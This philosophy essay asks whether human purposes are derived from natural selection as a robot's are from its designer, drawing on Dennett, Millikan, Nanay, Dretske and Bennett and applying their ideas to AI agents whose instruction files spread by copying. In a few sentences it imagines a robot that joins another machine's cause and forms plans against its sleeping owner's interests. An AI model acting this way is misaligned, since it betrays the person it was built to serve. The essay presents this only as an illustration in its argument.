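Others think talk of Mother Nature's purposes is dispensable. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that attributing beliefs to her makes no difference, because she simply does what she "desires". *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* classes Dennett's approach with views that treat purposive language as a useful shorthand for complicated causal histories. But if this language is only shorthand, natural selection has no intentionality from which ours could derive. Dennett insisted that natural selection's intentionality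 was as real as ours, only harder to see because it works on a much larger scale of time and size.

Millikan sided with Dennett in that 1987 chapter, but she does not think natural selection requires this kind of interpretation. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (Millikan 2021) compares two of Dennett's "stances", or ways of predicting behaviour. From the intentional stance, one predicts what a thing will do by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. From the design stance, one predicts that it will do what it was made to do, as when someone expects a smoke alarm to sound without knowing what is inside. Dennett thought the intentional stance was more basic, whereas Millikan thinks the design stance is.

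Her reason is that a few sensible actions do not by themselves justify expecting more. Suppose the ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper look like a few streets in Stockholm. That is no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of the city, unless somebody drew it as a map. Similarly, she argues, we can expect an animal to keep behaving rationally only because selection, or something that selection produced, designed it to. On this account, human rationality depends on selection, as Dennett said, but it depends on a history rather than on another set of purposes.

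### Derived in what sense?

In a passage quoted in *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog discussion of whether things like notebooks can be parts of a mind, Haugeland argued that some intentionality must be original, using photocopies as an analogy. A photocopy of a map shows Paris because the map it was copied from shows Paris, but the series cannot consist entirely of copies. Haugeland also defined derived intentionality strictly, as intentionality that comes from something else with the same content.

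Human thoughts are not derived in this strict sense. A person can think about Paris, but genes and natural selection are not about Paris. Fred Adams, who took part in the same discussion, said that Dennett and others confuse two kinds of derivation. Something is causally derived if a process produced it, and semantically derived if it means what some mind intended it to mean. The first mind on Earth had causes, but Adams does not believe in God, so he thinks no earlier mind could have given its thoughts their content.

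Adams and his co-author Ken Aizawa had already examined the argument in detail. Adams and Aizawa (2005), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, found that Dennett seemed to be arguing for four different claims:

1. Human beings lack original intentionality.
2. Human beings have only derived intentionality.
3. Original and derived intentionality are not really two different kinds.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

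They concluded that he had not established any of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also fit together poorly, because if there is no distinction, it makes little sense to say that people have only one of the two kinds. A charitable reader could take the second claim as what Dennett's opponents should conclude from their own premises, and the third as his own opinion. The blog's host reads him roughly this way, saying that Dennett doesn't believe in derived intentionality either. On that reading, though, Dennett would not be telling anyone that their purposes are derived.

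Adams and Aizawa add that if a developing brain acquires innate representations, they are not representations for the genes, because genes do not use them. They also think Dennett never dealt with what they call the problem of the lone thinker. If a state has content only because somebody interprets it, the thoughts of the only thinker in the world would seem to be about nothing, unless she interpreted them herself. Papineau raises a related difficulty in *Teleosemantics* (2016). We can explain a sentence's meaning by the thought people associate with it, but if that thought needs another thought to interpret it, the explanation never ends.

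Dennett's chain of derived purposes ends with natural selection, which doesn't need an interpreter. But this makes selection the process that produced original intentionality, and gives no reason to think that humans lack it. Neander held a similar view. According to *Modeling intentionality in the human brain*, she thought that most intentionality ultimately derives from simple sensory representations, whose own intentionality is underived.

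A thought's content can depend on other contents without being derived from them, as a commenter on the blog showed. The thought of a horse probably depends on the contents of perceptual states that represent simpler things, but none of those states means "horse". A defender of Dennett might still count a thought as derived whenever its content depends on anything else that has content. That definition is too loose, because it would make ordinary beliefs derived without any appeal to evolution.

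Menary (2010) complains that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of how thoughts get their content. He also questions how much the distinction between derived and underived representations matters for cognition, since they concede that the two differ only in how they get their content.

### Does selection design minds as programmers design programs?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues against the comparison on biological grounds. He first notes that having an outside cause does not make something derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. Calling a computer's intentionality derived means that the programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer's states are for. Dennett therefore has to show that natural selection is enough to explain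 what human minds are for.

Some philosophers doubt that selection explains any individual's traits. Suppose an animal has a daughter with a useful new trait and a son without it. The son dies young, and the daughter has a daughter of her own, who inherits the trait. Sober argues that mutation and inheritance explain why the granddaughter has it, and that her uncle's death is irrelevant. Neander replies that selection helps to explain such traits when its results accumulate over many generations. Nanay himself has defended a version of this reply for cases where resources are limited. The uncle's death might then matter, for instance because he would otherwise have eaten food that his sister needed.

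Nanay's main objection would stand even if Neander were right. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, the corkscrew that she designed and the corkscrew that has the function are the same object. But natural selection acted on the hearts of my ancestors, not on mine. Their history gives my heart a function only if my heart belongs to the same type as theirs, so Dennett needs a way to say what makes something a heart. Nanay argues that every available way fails:

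- **By function.** If a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular, because function is what it was supposed to explain.
- **By form.** Fish, frogs and mammals have hearts of very different designs, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- **By descent.** An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg descend from the same limb, yet a wing is not a foreleg. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because the amphibian's eyes do seem to be the same type of thing as the eagle's. Nanay thinks that the only relevant difference is that selection went on favouring eyes for the same effect, while limbs came to do something new. That brings function back in.

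Nanay concludes that a programmer's design explains a computer's intentionality, but that natural selection doesn't explain ours in the same way. He does not claim that computers cannot think.

This objection is weaker against Millikan's definition than against the simple picture that Nanay describes. Her definition starts with genes, which we can sort into families by copying alone, so we don't first have to decide whether wings and forelegs are the same type of thing. It then picks out the effects of those genes that explain why this eagle has them. Supporting the body on land is an earlier part of that explanation, and flying is a later part. To isolate the later part, we can use Griffiths's test for recent selection, which depends on mutation rates and population size, not on what the limb is for. Nanay's argument would also prove too much, because if this problem kept selection from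 giving minds a function, it would keep selection from giving hearts one too.

### What learning could add

Dretske conceded more to the robot than Searle did. He distinguished functions that people assign to a device from natural functions, which do not depend on anyone's interpretation or purposes. In his view, a creature's internal states get natural functions, and with them a definite meaning, when the creature learns from repeated experience. In a letter to Dennett, he wrote that an artifact could in principle acquire original intentionality but could not be created with it.

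On Dretske's view, the owner might install a warning signal in the robot that at first would mean danger only because she meant it to. If the robot then spent years learning which slopes give way, some of its states would come to be about unstable ground without her help. This resembles Butlin's view that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, though Dretske was concerned with meaning rather than goals.

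Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between when a state is acquiring its meaning and when it can be mistaken. During learning, a state that responds to both unstable ground and wet ground might be coming to mean both, and Fodor doubted that anything marks the point where learning ends. He added that Dretske could not account for innate representations. Dretske accepted this and said that there are no innate concepts or beliefs.

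Dennett answered that natural selection can do for a species whatever learning can do for an individual. Both work by trial and error. If a learned connection can get a natural function over a lifetime, an inherited connection can get one over many generations. That seems right, and selected-effects theorists who count learning as a source of functions already accept it.

Dennett's parallel between learning and natural selection does not support the claim that human purposes are derived. If learning can give a robot's states meanings of their own, and selection does the same thing more slowly, then people's evolved states have meanings of their own too. Dennett can still use the parallel against Dretske's claim that only learning creates original intentionality.

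### Wants without evolution

Jonathan Bennett, the other contributor to the 1993 exchange, largely agreed with Dennett about the mind. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asked how people could have explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He found two ideas in Dennett's attack on intrinsic intentionality. He accepted that what an animal wants depends on its relations to its surroundings as well as on what is inside it. But he rejected the idea that its wants must come from the purposes, or near-purposes, of something else, and he suspected that Dennett was confident of it partly because Dennett was sure that believers in intrinsic intentionality were wrong.

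Dennett argued for the second idea by claiming that without evolution one could never say that an animal had made a mistake. An animal that snaps up flies may sometimes snap up a bit of windblown bark. Perhaps it mistakes the bark for a fly, or perhaps it correctly sees something small and dark. Dennett would decide between these explanations by asking why selection favoured the behaviour. Bennett would look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it is trying to catch flies, and the bark was a mistake. A vending machine does too little to pass such a test, but Bennett thought this did not matter, because animals do much more.

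Bennett gave evolution a role in prediction. Suppose an animal has got food by running, swimming and climbing, and can now get it only by digging. Its past behaviour is a reason to expect it to dig only if something connects these cases. Evolution could connect them if the animal inherited many mechanisms because they got food for its ancestors. Learning could too, if the animal can find out what gets it food. Bennett concluded that intentionality rests on evolution or learning, and that an animal that learned without having evolved would be biologically absurd but not contradictory.

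Dennett replied that he could not yet see why Bennett thought this so different from his own view. He asked those who believe in deeper facts about meaning to show how, in complicated cases, such facts can do without the larger context of purposes that a simple machine needs. He did not address the distinction between depending on surroundings and coming from another's purposes.

Bennett's test for error is one answer, since it doesn't mention a designer's purposes. But the robot could pass it too, by getting fuel in dozens of ways and ignoring everything that merely looks like fuel. It would then want fuel by Bennett's test, whatever its owner intended. The test therefore treats the robot and the person alike, without making either one's wants derived.

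### What the robot and the person have in common

Much of this dispute arises because "derived" has several meanings. The robot's goal of protecting its owner and a parent's desire to protect her child may be derived in different senses.

| Meaning of "derived" | The robot's goal | The parent's desire |
|---|---|---|
| Something outside it helped to cause it | Yes | Yes |
| What it is about depends on history or surroundings, not only on what is inside | Yes | Yes, on Millikan's, Dennett's and Bennett's views |
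| It gets its content from something else with the same content | Yes, from the owner's wish to survive | No, because genes and natural selection have no wishes |
| Explaining it requires citing what somebody wanted the thing to do | Yes | No |

Dennett's argument establishes the first two similarities, which is enough to refute anyone who thinks that human purposes have no history, or that their content depends only on what is in the head. It does not establish the other two, which are the senses in which a sentence or a map is derived. So Nanay was right that "derived" applies to a designed machine in a sense that does not apply to people, even if his argument from types of trait does not show it.

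Human and robot purposes are both derived in a further sense. For Millikan, a product can get a derived function from the mechanism that made it, as a chameleon's new colour pattern does. A parent's plan to move to a safer street is new, so it gets its function from brain mechanisms that selection shaped. The robot's plan to cross a particular river gets its function from a planning system, which gets its function from the owner's intention, which gets its function from mechanisms like the parent's. Both plans' functions trace back to natural selection, but the robot's does so through somebody's purpose for the robot.

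The comparison in the table can have a different result for the robot's other goals. If the robot forms an alliance with a machine its owner never imagined, the goal of forming that alliance does not get its content from any thought of hers. But what she wanted still ultimately explains why the robot forms alliances at all. If the robot has also learned for itself which allies to trust, then on Dretske's view some of its states have meanings that do not come from her.

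These distinctions also don't determine whose goal it is. Basl and Sandler held that an ambition can be a child's own even if her parents instilled it. Someone could say the same about the robot. If it made a plan in the year 2300 that went against its sleeping owner's interests, it would be odd to call that plan the owner's.

The robot and the person do differ in what happens when they abandon their original purpose. If the robot joins another machine's cause and leaves the capsule in a flood plain, it has failed somebody who built it to protect her and who could complain if she woke up. A person who decides not to have children may leave some evolved mechanism unused, but she has not gone against anyone's wishes.

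## If human purposes are derived too, does any contrast with AI agents remain?

Dennett's survival-robot argument traces human purposes back to natural selection, and selected-effects theorists accept that part of it. This makes it less clear what it means to say that people have purposes of their own while AI agents have only borrowed ones. Dennett approached this question with a much simpler machine, the part of a vending machine that tests coins.

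### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett describes a coin detector in a soft-drink machine in the United States. When somebody inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put the detector into state Q. Accepting these discs is a mistake because the people who built and installed the detector wanted it to accept quarters. Nothing in the detector's physics makes it a mistake, since the discs and quarters affect the detector in the same way.

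Dennett then imagines moving the machine to Panama. He had heard from a coin dealer that vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, because American mints made both from the same stock. The detector therefore works as before, but its owners in Panama want quarter-balboas, so US quarters now count as the fakes. The meaning of state Q has changed from "there is a quarter in the slot" to "there is a quarter-balboa in the slot", although nothing inside the detector has changed.

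Dennett agreed with Millikan that the change depends on selection. If the Pepsi-Cola franchise holder in Panama picked the detector because it accepts quarter-balboas, its first acceptance there is already correct. If the detector arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once the owners notice that it is useful and keep it for that reason. Dennett adds that it would make no difference if someone forgot to reset the detector's counter and it still included more than a million American coins.

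Instruction files can change function in the same way. Suppose an accountant at an American firm writes "Flag any invoice over 10,000" to catch unusually large payments, and a firm in Tokyo copies the file. Ten thousand yen is a small sum, so the agents there flag almost every invoice. If the manager in Tokyo chose the file because she wants somebody to look at nearly every invoice, the flags do what she chose them for. If she never noticed the line, then on Millikan's definition the line is still for catching large payments, and most of its flags are false alarms.

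Dennett applied the same rules of interpretation to people. He imagined that Jones, who knows horses, travels to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, which Dennett calls schmorses. When Jones looks out of a window and sees one, he might be wrongly thinking that it is a horse or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse. Fodor, Searle and Dretske would say that one of these interpretations must be correct, unless the journey has confused Jones too badly for either to be. Dennett said that if both have good support, no further fact decides between them.

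He concluded that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, and that no deeper facts fix those meanings. Millikan also denies that people have this authority, but she thinks such facts usually exist.

### What the frog's detector is for

Frogs flick their tongues at small dark things that move past their eyes. These are usually flies, but an experimenter can get a frog to swallow a lead pellet. If the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", it is wrong about the pellet. If it means "small dark moving thing", it is right, and any mistake happens later in the brain. A cautious interpreter could also say that the signal means "fly or pellet or anything else that triggers it", in which case the frog never makes a mistake.

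Millikan rejects "small dark moving thing" as the meaning of the frog's signal because food, not darkness or movement, helped earlier frogs to reproduce. On her theory, the signal means roughly that there is frog food here, because snapping helped frogs survive only when that was true.

Neander gave a different kind of answer in her work on toads, which hunt worms. She argued that the toad's brain represents a small, elongated object moving in the direction of its longest axis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her main objection to answers like Millikan's is that a theory on which the frog's eye signals only food conflicts with the science of how animals see. Mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's visible features before invisible ones such as nutritional value.

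Pietroski illustrates the difference with an imaginary species called the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because the climbers avoided them. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, not the colour red. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because a kimu that saw a red flag among a crowd of snorf would happily join them. Millikan accepts this consequence.

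A similar question can arise for agents. Suppose a line in an instruction file tells agents to order from the first supplier on a list, and the most reliable suppliers happen to come first. Users copy the file because their orders arrive on time. Then somebody sorts the list by price, and the orders start arriving late. The line still works if it is for picking the first supplier, but it is failing if it is for getting goods from reliable suppliers. Millikan's reasoning favours the second description, because reliable delivery explains why users copied the file.

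Even her approach leaves some choices open. She asks whether the frog's signal concerns a fly, nutrition or particular protein molecules, and concludes that there is no principled way to decide how abstract the description should be. The offer to save an instruction file raises the same difficulty. If a program starts a new agent from every saved file, past offers that got a file saved also got an agent started. Millikan could say that the offer is for both, because it gets an agent started by getting a file saved. If the firm later stores saved files without starting agents from them, the offer still performs one of its two functions.

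Philosophers call these difficulties the indeterminacy problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes a solution, says a theory has the problem if it supports several contents for a state where science and common sense support only one.

Some unclear cases are harmless. Choi (2025), in *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, imagines a series of objects that begins with a chair and ends with a pile of sawdust. Nobody can say exactly where in the series the word "chair" stops applying, but this shows only that the word is vague. Millikan's uncertainty about the frog is partly like this. The coin detector is a harder case because a quarter and a quarter-balboa are separate kinds of coin, with nothing in between.

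Dennett thought that some indeterminacy of meaning is more than vagueness at the boundaries. Many animals, including fish and people, have visual mechanisms that respond strongly to symmetry around a vertical axis. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only vertically symmetric things in nature were other animals facing the viewer. The signal could therefore mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett held that the functions we can discover support some of these readings better than others, but that the signal has no exact meaning beyond those functions.

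### If every purpose is equally derived

One could conclude from all this that every purpose is equally derived, whether it belongs to a person, a designed agent or an agent shaped by uncontrolled selection. Natural selection gave an engineer her purposes, and she gives a purpose to a sentence she writes. If an offer gets into a file by accident and spreads because programs copy the files of agents that make the offer, selection among files gives the offer its purpose.

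If human purposes are derived too, we can't dismiss an AI agent's purposes just because they came from elsewhere. But this requires natural selection to give purposes in the same sense as an engineer does. If talk of nature's purposes is only a metaphor, the supposed equality between people and machines no longer holds.

The conclusion also leaves out where a purpose came from, which is what someone would most want to know about it. Imagine two agents that make the same offer. An engineer wrote the first agent's offer, while the second agent's file acquired it by accident and spread. If the engineer says she wanted the offer only to test the saving tool, we learn something about what her sentence is for, but nothing about the other agent's. Even Dennett's verdict on the coin detector depended on who had selected it and why.

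### If a purpose is original when its source represents nothing

Dennett and Millikan agree that natural selection contains no representation of what it produces, and Millikan adds that it contains nothing resembling belief or inference. One could therefore conclude instead that a purpose is original if it traces back to a source that lacks these features.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of original intentionality fits this conclusion. A theory that explains such intentionality by functions cannot use functions that depend on somebody's intentions, so the selection behind them must be non-intentional, but it need not be biological evolution.

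As stated, though, too many purposes qualify as original under this conclusion. The purpose of an engineer's sentence also goes back to natural selection, because it comes from her intention, which comes from an evolved brain. A purpose is original only if nobody else represented it and passed it on at any step between natural selection and the thing that has the purpose. Without "else", the condition would exclude many of a person's own plans, which often come from her earlier desires.

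A designed agent fails this condition. It has its purpose because its engineer had that purpose in mind for it. This can be true even of consequences she never considered. Dennett described a chess program that regularly brought its queen out early, although it contained no instruction to do so. Millikan says it matters whether this habit follows logically from the design or is merely caused by it. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to answer in as few words as possible. Leaving out greetings follows logically from that instruction, so on Millikan's reasoning it is part of the design. If brevity also makes the agent's answers ruder, the rudeness is only a side effect.

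The accidental offer that programs copied meets the condition. Its function is to get its file saved, because earlier offers did that, and nobody had a purpose in mind for it. A parent's desire to protect her child likewise evolved without anyone planning it. On this conclusion, an agent shaped by uncontrolled selection is more like people than an agent that people designed is.

It may even resemble some human purposes more than other human purposes do. If an advertiser sets out to make people want a particular watch and succeeds, the advertiser represented that purpose before the buyer had it. Her wish for the watch is still her own, but by this test it is less original than the offer.

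The offer resembles the parent's desire only in a limited way. The words "Offer to save this file" get their meaning from English speakers, regardless of why the sentence spread. So the offer's function can be original even though the meaning of its words is not. To have original meaning as well, an agent would need signals that got their meaning from selection.

Millikan's theory allows for such signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a beaver that splashes its tail when it senses danger, and other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because responding to it helped earlier beavers only when there was danger. Suppose a garbled line in their files makes some agents add a double tilde to the name of any document that fails to open and skip documents with that mark. These agents waste less time than others, and programs copy the files of the fastest agents. After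 many rounds of copying, the mark would mean "damaged", although nobody had given it that meaning.

This is a low standard for meaning, however. Colin Allen describes African acacia trees that release ethylene gas when antelopes eat their leaves. Trees downwind respond by producing more tannin, which can kill the antelopes. Allen points out that on Millikan's account the gas counts as a signal with intentionality, though trees presumably have no minds. An agent could therefore have original purposes, and even original signals, without otherwise being much like a person.

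### If the contrast is one of degree and route

A third possibility is to describe how each purpose came about instead of sorting purposes into original and derived. The table does this for a human desire and two agents' traits.

| Trait | If all purposes are equally derived | If originality needs a source that represents nothing | Route to the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's desire to protect her child | Derived | Original | Natural selection among ancestors |
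| A sentence that an engineer wrote | Derived | Derived | Natural selection, then the engineer's intention |
| An accidental offer that programs copied | Derived | Original | Selection among copies of a file |

Most real agents would acquire functions through both selection and deliberate editing. In the earlier example where some users added the offer to copies on purpose, selection caused about 44% of its spread and the editing caused the rest. These figures measure how much each cause contributed to the offer's spread, not how much of its function is the agent's own. The offer could have a complete function from selection and a complete derived function from the people who added it.

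Systems can also differ by degree in what they are able to do. Allen suggests comparing whether they can tell when their own representations are wrong. A thermostat can't distinguish a cold room from a coil someone has bent by hand, whereas people can doubt what they seem to see and check by touching it. Allen also reports an anecdote in which subordinate male vervet monkeys behaved better towards an infant when they could see its mother watching. After several sessions with a one-way mirror that hid her, the males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant.

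An agent that checks whether its file was saved ranks higher on this scale than the coin detector, which cannot check whether it has accepted a fake. An engineer could build this ability in, and an agent whose file spread by accident might lack it. So the designed agent could be more like a person in what it can do, even though it is less like one in how it got its purposes.

Allen doubts that there is one correct basis for comparing people, animals and machines, since researchers compare them for different reasons. The chance that he will end his sentence with a full stop is the same whether he grew up normally or came together by accident two seconds ago. Someone who only wants to predict an agent's next response can likewise ignore its history. But someone deciding whether to trust it with a new kind of task might want to consider that history, because it is evidence of what the agent's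 habits were good at achieving.

### Does depending on people mean getting a purpose from them?

One objection to comparing people with agents shaped by uncontrolled selection is that the agents run on computers that people build, in firms that people manage, and that users often decide which files spread. Natural selection among our ancestors needed none of this. If people created every condition under which the offer spread, its purpose may seem to come from them after all.

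The objection wrongly assumes that a purpose comes from whatever it depends on. Earlier frogs needed oxygen and gravity every time they caught a fly, but Millikan does not conclude that the frog's signal is partly about oxygen. She counts only conditions that varied with the signal. Similarly, files needed electricity and storage space whether or not they contained the offer, so these do not explain why the offer spread.

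Users are less like oxygen because what they did made the difference. But a trait can depend on what people do without getting its purpose from what they intend. Suppose users accept half of all offers because they find saved files convenient. If they instead accepted half out of curiosity, or a program accepted half at random, the offer would spread just as fast, and still because it gets files saved, so its function would be the same.

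By contrast, the derived function of the engineer's new sentence depends on her reason for writing it, even if nobody behaves differently. "Offer to save this file" has one derived function if she writes it to help users and another if she writes it to test the saving tool.

Some human functions also depend on conditions that people made. In most mammals, the ability to digest milk sugar declines after weaning, but many adults from populations with a long history of dairy farming keep it. This ability spread because people deliberately kept animals for milk, though not so that their descendants could digest it. Depending on human arrangements is therefore not enough to make a function derived. If it were, the enzyme that digests milk sugar in these adults would get its function from farmers' plans for their herds.

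The objection is stronger where people set up conditions to achieve a result. An engineer who runs a tournament to find agents that people will reuse has a purpose for the winning files, whether or not she reads them. Almost every agent also runs on a model that developers trained to follow instructions. When a model follows the accidental sentence and makes an offer, the offer has what Millikan would call the derived function of carrying out an instruction. That function comes from the developers. If the model misreads the sentence and offers to delete the file, the offer fails by both the developers' standard and the lineage's.

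An agent in today's conditions will therefore have some purposes that came from people, however its instructions spread. But the objection leaves intact the claim about particular traits. The offer can have the function of getting its file saved even if nobody wanted that, although the model making the offer has the function of following instructions because somebody wanted it to follow them.

### Functions as facts or as interpretations

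Dennett argued that human purposes come from natural selection. Someone who thinks that agents have functions of their own might welcome this argument, because if a critic says that an agent's purposes are only borrowed, they can reply that everybody's are. But Dennett also argued that where well-supported interpretations of a function compete, there is no fact about which is correct. The two claims fit together for him, since he thought that selection leaves no text behind that could settle the matter. He compared the search for such a text to looking for a user's manual that nobody ever wrote.

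Dennett went further and questioned the authority of history. Someone might set out to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight, and he thought the maker's intention does not settle what the object is for. The franchise holder in Panama may also be a fool, so his choice is one more event that needs interpreting. To predict which descriptions will stay useful, Dennett thought it better to look at what a thing does well than at how people developed it.

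This conflicts with selected-effects theory and is hard to square with his verdict on the coin detector. In that case, two detectors with the same abilities could differ in function on their first day in Panama because somebody had chosen one and the other had arrived by mistake. If present abilities are the better guide, the two detectors should have the same function. Similarly, two agents with identical files, weights and tools would have the same functions even if one agent's offer had spread through copying and the other's was new. An engineer's dated records of every copy would not be a better guide to those functions than what the agents do now.

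Millikan answers that Dennett confuses uncertainty in the evidence about the past with uncertainty in the past itself. She also thinks he wrongly applies an idea about language to natural selection. W. V. Quine argued that rival translations of a speaker's words could fit all the evidence, because a translator who reinterprets some words can always adjust the others to match. Quine's argument depends on a network of beliefs that support one another. Natural selection has no beliefs, so a doubt about one function does not spread to the rest.

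She accepts that history itself can be unclear, but she thinks it is unclear only in particular places. The size of a peacock's tail is a compromise between attracting mates and being able to fly. A sense organ might be under similar pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information, which would make its signals ambiguous. A trait that is changing from one function to another may serve both for a time. On her view, it is enough that there is a fact about which functions are definite and which are not, so the theorist does not have to find a definite function in each case.

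Millikan is right that missing records do not make functions a matter of interpretation. The offer spread for whatever reason it did, even if nobody kept the old instruction files. But this doesn't answer Dennett's point about the frog and the symmetry detector, since even a complete history would allow several descriptions of the same success. Millikan treats this as vagueness, while Dennett takes it as a sign of what functions are like in general. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, also resists the idea that the content of a mental state is partly a matter of how we interpret it. She suspects that this position, when pressed, turns into one of the alternatives it was supposed to avoid, such as the view that mental states have no content.

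On Dennett's view, agents can have functions on the same terms as animals. He thinks hearts are for pumping because no rival interpretation makes as much sense, and he could likewise say that an offer that spread only by getting files saved is for getting files saved. The view runs into trouble when a function that selection produced conflicts with one that people intended. Whether agents have functions of their own matters most in these cases, but these are also the cases where people are likely to defend rival interpretations.

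In the earlier case, an engineer wanted offers only after successful tasks, but a shorter sentence that prompted them every time took over. For Millikan, an agent that makes no offer after a failed task malfunctions by its lineage's standard but not by the engineer's, and both are facts about its history. If Dennett is right and both interpretations of the agent's purpose have good support, there may be no fact about whether it malfunctioned. Defenders of agents' functions who relied on his whole argument would show that an agent's purposes are no more derived than a person's, but they could no longer insist that this agent has a purpose different from the engineer's.
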